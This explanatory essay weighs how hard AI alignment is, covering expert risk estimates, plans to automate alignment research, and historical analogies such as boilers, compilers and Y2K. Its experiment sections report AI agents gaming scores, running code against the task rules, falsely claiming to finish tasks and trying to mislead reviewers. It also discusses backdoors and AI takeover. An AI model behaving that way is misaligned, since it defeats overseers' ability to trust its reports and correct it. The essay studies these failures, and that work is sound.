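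Specialists still disagree, but around the start of 2026 several were becoming less worried. Transformer reports that Garriga-Alonso had left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on alignment. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment research. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, found that basic methods of scalable oversight worked better than he expected. He thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it, and puts it at about 7% if governments cooperate and invest seriously in safety.

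The mood was more pessimistic by the autumn. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (wennerberg, 2026) quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would have killed or enslaved people or otherwise ended normal life. These are personal judgements about different outcomes over different periods, so they can't be averaged or plotted as a trend.

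Paul Christiano's position is the most telling because he had long argued that researchers could produce the dangerous failures early and learn from them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and that he wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. The two views are consistent because researchers can learn from early failures only if they have time to study them before the next model arrives.

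## The plan to have AI systems solve alignment

AI companies hope to make up for a shortage of time and researchers by having AI systems do much of the work on alignment. People would need to align only a system about as good at alignment research as they are, and that system would then work out how to align its more capable successors. This plan is the strongest current version of the optimists' view that developers can solve problems as they arise, because it would add more research labour as the problems grew.

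### Leike's argument

Leike's *Alignment is not solved* accepts that aligning a superintelligence might be extremely difficult, but argues that people never have to do it themselves. They need a model that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. Leike argues that building this model is much easier, because its developers know the field and can understand the work of a researcher at their own level. If people could work out how to align a superintelligence, the model could too. Leike also expects today's models to develop into such a researcher gradually, so developers can adjust their safeguards at each step.

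In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a chain in which the first research agent would gather evidence on whether the second is safe to use, the second would do the same for the third, and so on up to a superintelligence. If each step up in ability is small, every agent may be able to manage the research its successor requires. People would gradually move from doing the research to judging it, much as a funding body judges the projects it paid for.

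Leike's evidence that the first link is close is how Anthropic's own work changed during 2025. At the start of the year, people wrote most of the research code by hand. By the end, Claude wrote almost all of it, did most of the transcript reading, and had passed the alignment team's interview on brainstorming research ideas. In an informal poll, managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. That is a large share, but managers who thought the tools could replace a researcher would have offered far more.

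Models may still lack what researchers call taste, a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Leike thinks developers can compensate by having models try many ideas, keep the ones that work and repeat the most interesting results. If that fails, people could choose which ideas to pursue while models do the engineering, which takes far more time.

### Judging research and producing it

People can supervise research they didn't do only if judging it is easier than producing it. OpenAI stated this premise in 2022, when Leike led its alignment team. The premise holds for many tasks. A hard sudoku, for example, may take an hour to fill in and a minute to check. But researchers have no exact rules, like those of sudoku, for checking a claim that a training method produces honest models.

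Scientists have a mixed record of judging claims without exact rules. In 2015 a large group of psychologists reported repeating 100 published experiments, all from papers that had passed expert review. Of the original experiments, 97 had found a statistically significant effect, but only about a third of the repeats did. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a substance that 19th-century physicists believed carried light waves. Physicists abandoned it only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

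Physics recovered because experiments kept exposing mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can count on this, since a company that wrongly judges a powerful model safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, which have a clear test of success, from "fuzzy" ones, on which reasonable experts disagree. Writing the code for an experiment is crisp, but deciding what the experiment implies about a future model is fuzzy, and people may get it wrong in the same direction every time.

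Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) points out that people can also judge the process behind a piece of research, as a patient may trust a diagnosis because of the doctor's training. AI systems could help people judge the research itself, but Carlsmith doubts that they can help very much. It seems hard, for example, to equip online gig workers to evaluate new work in string theory.

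### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* an experiment at Anthropic that gave AI agents a well-defined version of an alignment problem. People may one day have to train models that know more than they do. As a small-scale substitute, the researchers had a weak model teach a stronger one to identify which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The weak model labelled the training examples, with many mistakes, and the strong model had to learn the task from those labels without copying the mistakes.

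They scored each teaching method by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR. This is the student's improvement over its teacher, divided by the improvement it would have made with correct labels. Suppose, with invented figures, that the teacher is right 60% of the time and that the student would reach 80% if it learned from correct labels. If it reaches 70% with the teacher's labels, then

PGR = (70 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.5.

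A student no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as it would with correct labels scores 1.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, equivalent to 64.6% in the invented example. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing and testing their own ideas and sharing their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97, equivalent to 79.4%. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. But the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they had many chances to fit their methods to the test.

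The result partly held outside the original task. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 on judging computer code, the latter about twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. The researchers also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's own training system. The gain was half a percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance.

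The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They could discover the correct label for an example by submitting each possible label in turn and seeing which raised the score. On the coding task, they ran the programs to see whether they worked instead of training a model to judge them, as the task required. The researchers disqualified these entries, but whenever they closed one loophole, the agents found others.

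This experiment supports Leike's premise about judging, because Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. But they could calculate a PGR only because they had the correct labels, which nobody would have for a task that only a superintelligence can do.

### Ten known faults

Chen, Wen and Kirchner moved from a substitute problem to actual misbehaviour in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults in small, openly available models, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which here meant agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed was limited to about half an hour of training on one chip.

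Each method's score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result it closed, combined across several public tests. A method that failed to improve results on even one test scored zero overall, and the researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking). For all ten faults, the top method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

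Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety research to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the people couldn't revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' winning entry was the best of roughly 150. The more striking result is that agents did no better when given a human idea to start from.

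The experiment closest to Leike's plan gave a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, about 60 hours to correct all ten faults together in an early version of a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap in automated audits, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is the best evidence so far that one step of the plan can work.

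Sonnet 5 is only slightly less capable than Opus 4.8, though, scoring 156 to its 158 on the ability index that Chen and colleagues used. The early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing the same audit score that the researchers reported. The researchers did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which in the o3 experiment made a model more likely to side with its grader.

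### Research without a proof checker

Agents in these experiments always had a score to aim at. Mathematicians are in an even better position, since software can confirm a proof that nobody understands as a whole, as it did with the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Alignment has no equivalent of a proof checker. Developers can count how often a model lies in a test. But they want to know whether a more capable model will lie when it could gain a great deal by doing so, and they can't safely find out by giving it the chance.

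Leike replies that researchers have already made much of the field measurable, with scores such as PGR and automated audit results. For other research, they could write a marking scheme, let the agents exploit its weaknesses, and tighten it until the agents had to produce something useful. The April experiment went roughly this way, and it worked to the extent that people could recognise the cheating.

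Bowkis and colleagues argue that people will recognise fewer of the agents' mistakes as the work gets harder. Training an agent to satisfy reviewers removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. The cheating that developers measure today is often easy to spot. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of a set of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task 29% of the time. In both cases, the cheating was easy to spot because everyone knew in advance that an honest agent would fail.

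A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* worries that research on AI's abilities may be easier to automate than alignment research, because companies can judge it by measures as plain as revenue. If so, automation would speed up work on AI's abilities more than work on alignment. Chen and colleagues expect some slowing too, because although their agents could test a correction in half an hour, more serious faults may appear only after a model has worked on something for days.

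### Copies that share mistakes

A commenter on Leike's essay objects that human science is trustworthy because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. A research programme staffed by copies of one model loses much of this protection. Bowkis and colleagues think the loss matters most when someone combines many results into a single judgement about whether a model is safe.

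Suppose a company initially thinks a new model is as likely to be dangerous as safe. It runs three tests that a safe model always passes and a dangerous one passes a third of the time. If the tests are independent, a dangerous model passes all three only once in 27 attempts, so after three passes the chance that the model is dangerous is

1 ÷ (1 + 27) ≈ 3.6%.

But if the tests share a blind spot, so that any model that passes one passes them all, the second and third add nothing and the chance is

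1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 25%.

Each test result is correct in both cases. The company's mistake is to count one piece of evidence three times.

Copies of a model don't always make the same mistakes, which gives optimists a partial answer. In 2025 Anthropic tested an agent that tried to discover a hidden aim researchers had trained into another model. The agent succeeded in 13% of single attempts, and in 42% when it could pool the findings of many attempts. The nine agents in the April experiment also made more progress when each started from a different suggestion. Developers could add variety by using models from several companies, although those models learn from much the same text.

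Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 do the research, approve the code beforehand and look for cheating afterwards. The last check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but a few had tried to mislead the reviewer. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the check caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning. The count would not include any trick that Opus 4.8 can't recognise.

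### Trusting the helper

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that no AI could be both capable enough to solve alignment and safe enough to use. They say a human-level system could not solve it, and an honest one would tell its developers so. A system smarter than human geniuses might solve it, but nobody should build or trust one until someone has solved alignment.

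Optimists can reject the first half of this dilemma, because the helper may not need to outdo a genius if thousands of copies can each do a year's competent research without supervision. Recent mathematics also counts against the second half, since AI systems have proved results that no mathematician had been able to prove, and people are still in charge. However, an AI can assist a mathematician without knowing anything about how people supervise AI, whereas an AI doing alignment research has to know exactly how a misaligned system might get caught. If that AI were itself misaligned, this is the knowledge that would be most useful to it.

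Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* calls automating alignment research "a very good plan", but warns that aligning the automated researcher may itself require solving some of the hard problems. That depends on which comes first, a model good enough to do the research or misalignment that people can't see. Hubinger also expects the work to need a lot of human involvement when the hard problems arrive, because people who haven't worked on those problems won't know what to ask of an automated researcher or how to tell whether it is doing well.

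### Whether there will be time

Even a capable and honest AI system might take a while to solve alignment, and Hubinger fears that a company racing its competitors won't wait. Dickens's imagined company, which skips safety work it knows how to do, would be no safer if it had learned how from AI systems. Leike also acknowledges the time pressure, since the automation that helps alignment research may make AI's abilities improve much faster.

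One reply is that companies could slow down and put more of their AI labour into safety. Carlsmith takes this view and considers restraint extremely important. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* he concludes that despite the many ways the plan could fail, "we should be trying extremely hard to make it work". But Ryan Greenblatt told Transformer that people had put less work into strategies for scalable oversight than he had hoped.

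### Irving, Yudkowsky and Christiano

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* with Bowkis and others, nevertheless thinks Yudkowsky is much too pessimistic. The two debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), they began by taking turns stating beliefs the other might reject, and held a hand higher or lower to show how much they disagreed. Yudkowsky said that aligning a superintelligence was "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

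Irving's disagreement does not mean he is confident in the companies' plan. In 2018 he and two colleagues proposed debate, one of the best-known methods of scalable oversight, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges who won. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose. The 2026 paper with Bowkis says that debate and similar methods may not be enough for automated alignment research, because they have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share flaws.

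In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, Irving said he expects a "phase shift" as models surpass human intelligence. He is now chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit that uses mathematical theory and small experiments to look for problems that today's models are too weak to show. A proof that some family of methods must fail would be useful even without a complete solution, because companies could drop those methods before relying on them. He told 80,000 Hours that slowing AI down would be hard, but that an agreement among fewer than ten people could probably do it.

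Irving and Yudkowsky therefore agree that good behaviour in today's models is not enough, but they disagree about whether people can still find better methods. Yudkowsky's claim on this point is as much about institutions as technology, so a company that funds the right research could prove it wrong even if everything he has written about the difficulty of the problem is correct.

Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a more specific assessment in November in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow, and the chance of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%. According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting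 people control a superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find the solution while they are rapidly improving.

The overall odds could still be better than even. Two approaches that each had a 50% chance, and whose failures were unrelated, would give a 75% chance that at least one worked, though developers would have to know which one to rely on. Christiano's view makes automated research both more important and more worrying, because the AI systems would have to find the missing method when people were least able to check it.

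### Tools that improved themselves

Earlier engineers used their tools to help make better ones. In 1840 Joseph Whitworth, an English toolmaker, described how to make a very flat metal plate without a flat one to copy. A worker coats one plate with dye, rubs another against it, and scrapes away the high spots that the dye reveals until the two match. Two plates can also match if one bulges where the other is hollow, so the worker compares both with a third. All three can match one another in every position only if they are all flat. Toolmakers used such plates to build more accurate machines, then used those machines to build even better ones.

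Whitworth's method for making flat plates is a real precedent for optimists, since the finished plates were more accurate than anything the worker started with. It worked because three plates with the same error geometrically cannot all fit together, but nothing comparable stops three AI systems doing alignment research from agreeing on a wrong answer.

Compilers are a closer precedent. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions a computer can run, and programmers use each version of a compiler to build the next. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed that someone could alter a compiler so that it would insert a backdoor into other programs and pass the alteration on to every later version of itself. Programmers who read the compiler's source code would find nothing wrong.

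In 2005 David Wheeler published a way to detect the trick by using a second compiler of different origin to rebuild the first. If the first compiler has not been tampered with, the rebuilt version should eventually produce exactly the same instructions, so any difference is a warning. A company could likewise have a rival's model repeat its AI system's alignment research. But two honest researchers may reach different conclusions about a fuzzy question, so a disagreement between the two models would not show that either had been tampered with.

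## What the cases share and where AI differs

Whitworth's toolmakers could see from the dye that a plate was uneven, scrape it and try again. Engineers who built boilers, airliners and reactors also discovered their mistakes, but the cases differ in how soon they did, how much harm the mistakes caused and who was harmed.

The table compares six fields with AI. A dagger (†) marks an entry that optimists and pessimists dispute. Disputed entries in the last row give the pessimists' view.

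| Case | Could the field survive its failures? | How fast did failures show? | Was theory ahead of practice? | Was there an opponent? | Who paid for accidents? | How much time was there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large projects | Yes | Over months or years | Usually | No | Funders and taxpayers | Most could finish late |
| Steam boilers | Yes | At once, but causes took decades to find | No | No | Crews and passengers, later insurers | Over a century |
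| Airliners | Yes | At once, though fatigue built up unseen | Mostly | No | Passengers, crews and airlines | About fifty years |
| Nuclear energy | Yes | Within seconds or hours, but cancers took years | Mostly | No | Workers, neighbours and taxpayers | Decades |
| Spacecraft | Yes, but not the lost mission | Often only in flight | Yes | No | Space agencies and some crews | Years before each launch |
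| Computer security | Yes, so far | Often after years | Partly | Yes | Mostly users | Decades, with no end date |
| Current AI | Yes, so far | Often within days, unless a model hides them | No | People who attack it, and perhaps the model† | Often outsiders | Months between models |
| Superintelligence | No† | Perhaps too late to correct† | Not yet | Yes, if misaligned† | Everyone† | Anything from a year to decades† |

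### What went with success

All six older fields survived their failures, so they can't show what happens when a field doesn't. Any list of past technologies has this gap, because no one would be alive to study a technology that had killed everyone. Mars probes come closest to having to succeed on the first critical try, but the agencies that lost probes could build more.

The cases differ in the other columns. Boiler makers could work with bad theories because they could see what broke and try again, while spacecraft engineers needed good theory to make up for the trials they couldn't run. Good theory and second attempts can partly substitute for each other, but pessimists fear that the builders of a superintelligence will have neither.

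It also helped when the people who could prevent an accident had to pay for it, as boiler insurers and airlines did. The customer usually bears the cost of a security breach rather than the software company, and current AI looks more like software in this respect.

Computer security is the only one of the six cases with an opponent, and the only one where the supply of serious faults seems endless. However, the damage from each attack has so far been limited.

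We can't separate the effects of individual features using six famous cases that differ in several ways at once. But the cases do help locate the disagreement, which is mostly about the bottom row. LeCun expects gradual progress, so he would answer "yes" in the first column, which makes the other entries matter much less. Yudkowsky answers "no" and would want far better entries in every other column before anyone went ahead.

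### Olah's scale in person-years

The table leaves out how much work each field needed, which is part of what Olah's scale measures. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that work in person-years, where one person-year is one person working full time for a year. The estimates are rough and were made with language models, mainly Claude and ChatGPT.

| Work | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
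| Boiler safety, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Apollo and the rocketry that led to it, 1903 to 1972 | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P vs. NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety, 2001 to early 2026 | 3,600–27,000 |

Most of the work on boilers was inspection, which took 10,000–20,000 person-years. The scientists who worked out the theory of heat account for only 500–1,200. The total is rough, since the low estimates for the separate kinds of work add up to 12,600, not 15,000. The end date is also generous, because American boilers killed 383 people in 1905. The boiler figure covers only safety work, while the Apollo figure covers all the engineering, so the hundredfold gap between them exaggerates the difference in safety work.

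The range for AI safety is wide partly because ChatGPT and Claude gave different estimates. When asked to search beyond one published count, ChatGPT at one point estimated 12,000–26,000 and Claude 5,300–8,700. The essay found no clear reason for the difference. Its range runs from the lowest to the highest figure across all the attempts, with about 10,000 as the middle.

It then looked up when the older fields had done the same amount of work.

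| Person-years done | Boiler safety reached this | Rocketry reached this |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | About 1870 | About 1945 |
| 10,000 | 1880–1890 | About 1950 |
| 27,000 | 1895 or later | About 1954 |

According to the essay, engineers had nearly solved boiler safety by the 1880s. In 1950, rocket engineers were still working from captured German V-2s, and most informed people would have put a Moon landing decades or generations away. The essay places AI safety between these two points and concludes that alignment will probably take more work than boiler safety but less than Apollo, unless it requires a fundamentally new idea.

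That judgement depends on how far AI safety has got, which is disputed. Someone who expects today's methods to fail on a superintelligence would say that most of the 10,000 person-years produced no progress. Person-years are also a limited measure, as P vs. NP shows. It has taken perhaps a fifth as much labour as boiler safety, and nobody can say how much remains.

A reader of *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* objected that a researcher in the 2020s achieves more in a year than one in the 1800s did. The author replied that his guess that the work is 10–20% done already accounts for this, because it rests mainly on the last five years. That answers the objection to his guess, but the objection still applies to the comparison with 1880 or 1950, which counts every person-year equally.

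### How long the work would take

Suppose people have done 10,000 person-years of AI safety work, are now doing 2,000 a year, and increase that rate by 25% annually. The growth rate is an assumption. After t years the total is

10,000 + (2,000 ÷ ln 1.25) × (1.25ᵗ − 1) ≈ 10,000 + 8,960 × (1.25ᵗ − 1).

It reaches 30,000, the high estimate for boilers, in about 5 years, and 3.5 million, the estimate for Apollo, in about 27. The Apollo estimate is more than a hundred times larger but takes only about five times as long to reach, because the workforce keeps growing. By the end, the workforce would number about 780,000, nearly twice Apollo's at its peak. Few fields grow by a quarter every year for 27 years, so the 27-year projection is much less believable than the 5-year one.

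The best available count is lower than 2,000. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) by Stephen McAleese found about 1,100 people working full time on AI safety, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The technical workforce was growing by 21% a year and the rest by about 30%, so 25% is a reasonable overall rate. One commenter noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had risen with each revision, and suggested that the true current number was 50–100% higher, which would be 1,650 to 2,200 people. McAleese thought a change in his method might explain some of the revisions.

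Counting only the 600 technical staff, growing at 21%, puts the two dates about 10 and 37 years away. The essay's guess falls in between. If 10,000 person-years is 10–20% of the job and progress keeps pace with effort, the whole job is 50,000–100,000 person-years, which would take about 8 to 11 years at the pace in the example. The essay's author hopes for at least five years before AI matches people, and wants the field to grow by 50% a year. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, which would be too little time even for a problem the size of boiler safety.

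AI labour could bring all these dates forward. The essay describes a scenario in which trustworthy AI systems contribute millions of person-years of work in a few years. The work would then take as long as people needed to check it, and nobody has estimated how long that would be.

### How each side chooses its cases

In the comments on his count, McAleese compared AI safety with other technical projects, using figures from ChatGPT. By those figures, about 3,000 researchers worked on the human genome and a similar number work on site at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. He took this as a sign that a few thousand talented, focused people can make progress on a major problem. But he was choosing from projects that people remember, and most of those succeeded, although one on his list, the fusion experiment ITER, is still unfinished. He also noted that Newton worked out the law of gravitation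 alone, which is a good reason not to read much into headcounts.

People arguing about AI often choose comparisons in this way, and not always deliberately. In *Against most AI risk analogies*, Matthew Barnett discusses a comparison that the researcher Ajeya Cotra passed on from a podcast. It likens training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but tear your face off when grown. Barnett asks why the animal wasn't a golden retriever. Either animal can illustrate a possible outcome, but neither is evidence of how likely that outcome is. He wants people to argue from the details of real AI systems instead.

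A commenter replied that the AI systems don't exist yet, so Barnett has no details to argue from either. Barnett had called his own picture of friendly, socially integrated AI a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends", which the commenter considered another analogy, only less explicit. The reply has some merit, because unstated comparisons are harder to criticise than stated ones. Barnett's question about the dog is still a good test of any comparison, including LeCun's turbojet and Pinker's food processor.

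Comparisons can sway people even when they add no information. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review of 55 analogies for AI, cites an experiment in which people read about crime described as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read about a beast were keener on policing and punishment, although most people in both groups favoured them. The review warns that an analogy can leave out an important trait of a technology or suggest one it doesn't have. Comparing AI to a turbojet leaves out the chance of an opponent, while comparing it to computer security may suggest an opponent that training would never create.

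*Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) goes further and calls today's AI a fundamentally new concept, unlike any earlier technology. A poor comparison can still be useful if someone works out why it fails, as Hatz argues about nuclear policy. The right cases also depend on the question. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) drew on internet governance, consumer products and energy policy, and found lessons about openness and early regulation. Those cases are sensible sources for such lessons, but they offer little evidence about whether a machine will work the first time.

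Using many comparisons at once reduces the temptation to pick a favourite. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected reference classes including new species, earlier inventions, defective products and known threats to humanity. Depending on how he combined them, the starting estimate for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The averaging method mattered a great deal. For species that die out when a more capable one appears, one kind of average gave 6.7% and another 0.5%.

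Critics call this exercise "reference-class tennis" because each side keeps answering the other's case with a new one. Freitas-Groff replies that it at least shows which cases a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. People who are very worried, for example, tend to need the comparison with what humans did to other animals. This is useful, but a range this wide resolves almost none of the disagreement. Flyvbjerg could compare a proposed railway with many finished ones, but nobody has built a superintelligence that could serve as a comparison.

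### Why solved problems look easy

Knowing how an event turned out makes that outcome seem more likely. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and rate the chances of several outcomes. He told some of them that a particular outcome had occurred, and they rated it as more likely than people who were told no outcome did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

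"Steam engine" sounds like an easy level on Olah's scale partly because few people know that boilers took two centuries to become safe. The same thing may be happening with language models. Now that they interpret ordinary requests correctly, people easily forget how difficult that once looked.

Hindsight can mislead pessimists as well. Before Challenger, managers saw the O-ring damage among many other faults that never destroyed a shuttle, so the warning was less obvious then than it looks now. Forecasts written down in advance are the best protection against this bias, but few forecasts about alignment are precise enough to score.

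### The year-2000 bug

A problem that people solve before it does harm can be even harder to judge afterwards. Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year. In 2000, a program calculating the age of someone born in 1960 might subtract 60 from 0 and get −60. Programmers knew what was wrong, but they had to find every place where it mattered.

Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* puts the cost of preparing for Y2K at about $100 billion in the United States and $300–500 billion worldwide. The fault was simple, but companies still underestimated the work. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a 1999 report from the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists ten large companies that had raised their cost estimates. AT&T's went from $300 million to $900 million, and McDonald's from $8 million to $30 million.

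Very little broke on 1 January 2000, and according to Newsday the public came to regard Y2K as a joke or even a hoax. Sceptics could point out that South Korea and Russia had done little to prepare and escaped too. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* replies that software makers sent their patches all over the world, so those who did nothing benefited from the work of others. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* adds that observers had underestimated how much repair work other countries did in the last two months of 1999. According to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, the committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, also said there were more failures abroad than the press reported, because people were embarrassed to admit them.

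These explanations are plausible, but someone who had wasted the money would have reason to give them too. Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee on the problem, saw private companies' spending as independent proof that the money was well spent. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reports his argument that companies had also spent heavily, and that their boards would never have let them squander the money. But the boards had heard the same warnings as the government, so their spending shows only that they believed those warnings.

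The economist John Quiggin complains that hardly anyone seriously researched whether the effort to fix the Y2K bug was worth it. His *Y2K* notes that an American report called the repairs a success but also concluded that small businesses had been right to "fix on failure", meaning to wait until something broke. By contrast, Thomas (2017) credits the heroic efforts of some of the people involved. He knew the problem well and had led international work on it at Deloitte & Touche, a consulting firm that sold the remedy.

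Both may be right about different systems. Fixing a system after it fails is a form of iteration, and it suits a shop whose till prints the wrong date, but it would have been reckless for air traffic control. The dispute over AI is similar, with optimists expecting failures that can be fixed, like the shop's, and pessimists expecting at least one that nobody can repair.

*Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment* recommends Y2K as an example of people coordinating to prevent a disaster. The people fixing it had unusual advantages. They knew the deadline decades ahead and agreed on what a correct program would do. They could also set a test computer's clock forward to see what happened, and the programs did not detect the test and behave better because of it.

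The Y2K bug is also a warning about how people will judge AI safety work. If nothing terrible happens, some will call the work unnecessary, while those who gave the warnings will say it succeeded, and the lack of a disaster won't settle who is right. AI developers can test this better than the programmers of 1999 could, because they can train one copy of a model with a safety method and another without it, and compare the two. That can show whether today's models need the method. The same test would be unsafe for a superintelligence, because the copy without the method would be the system they were trying not to build.
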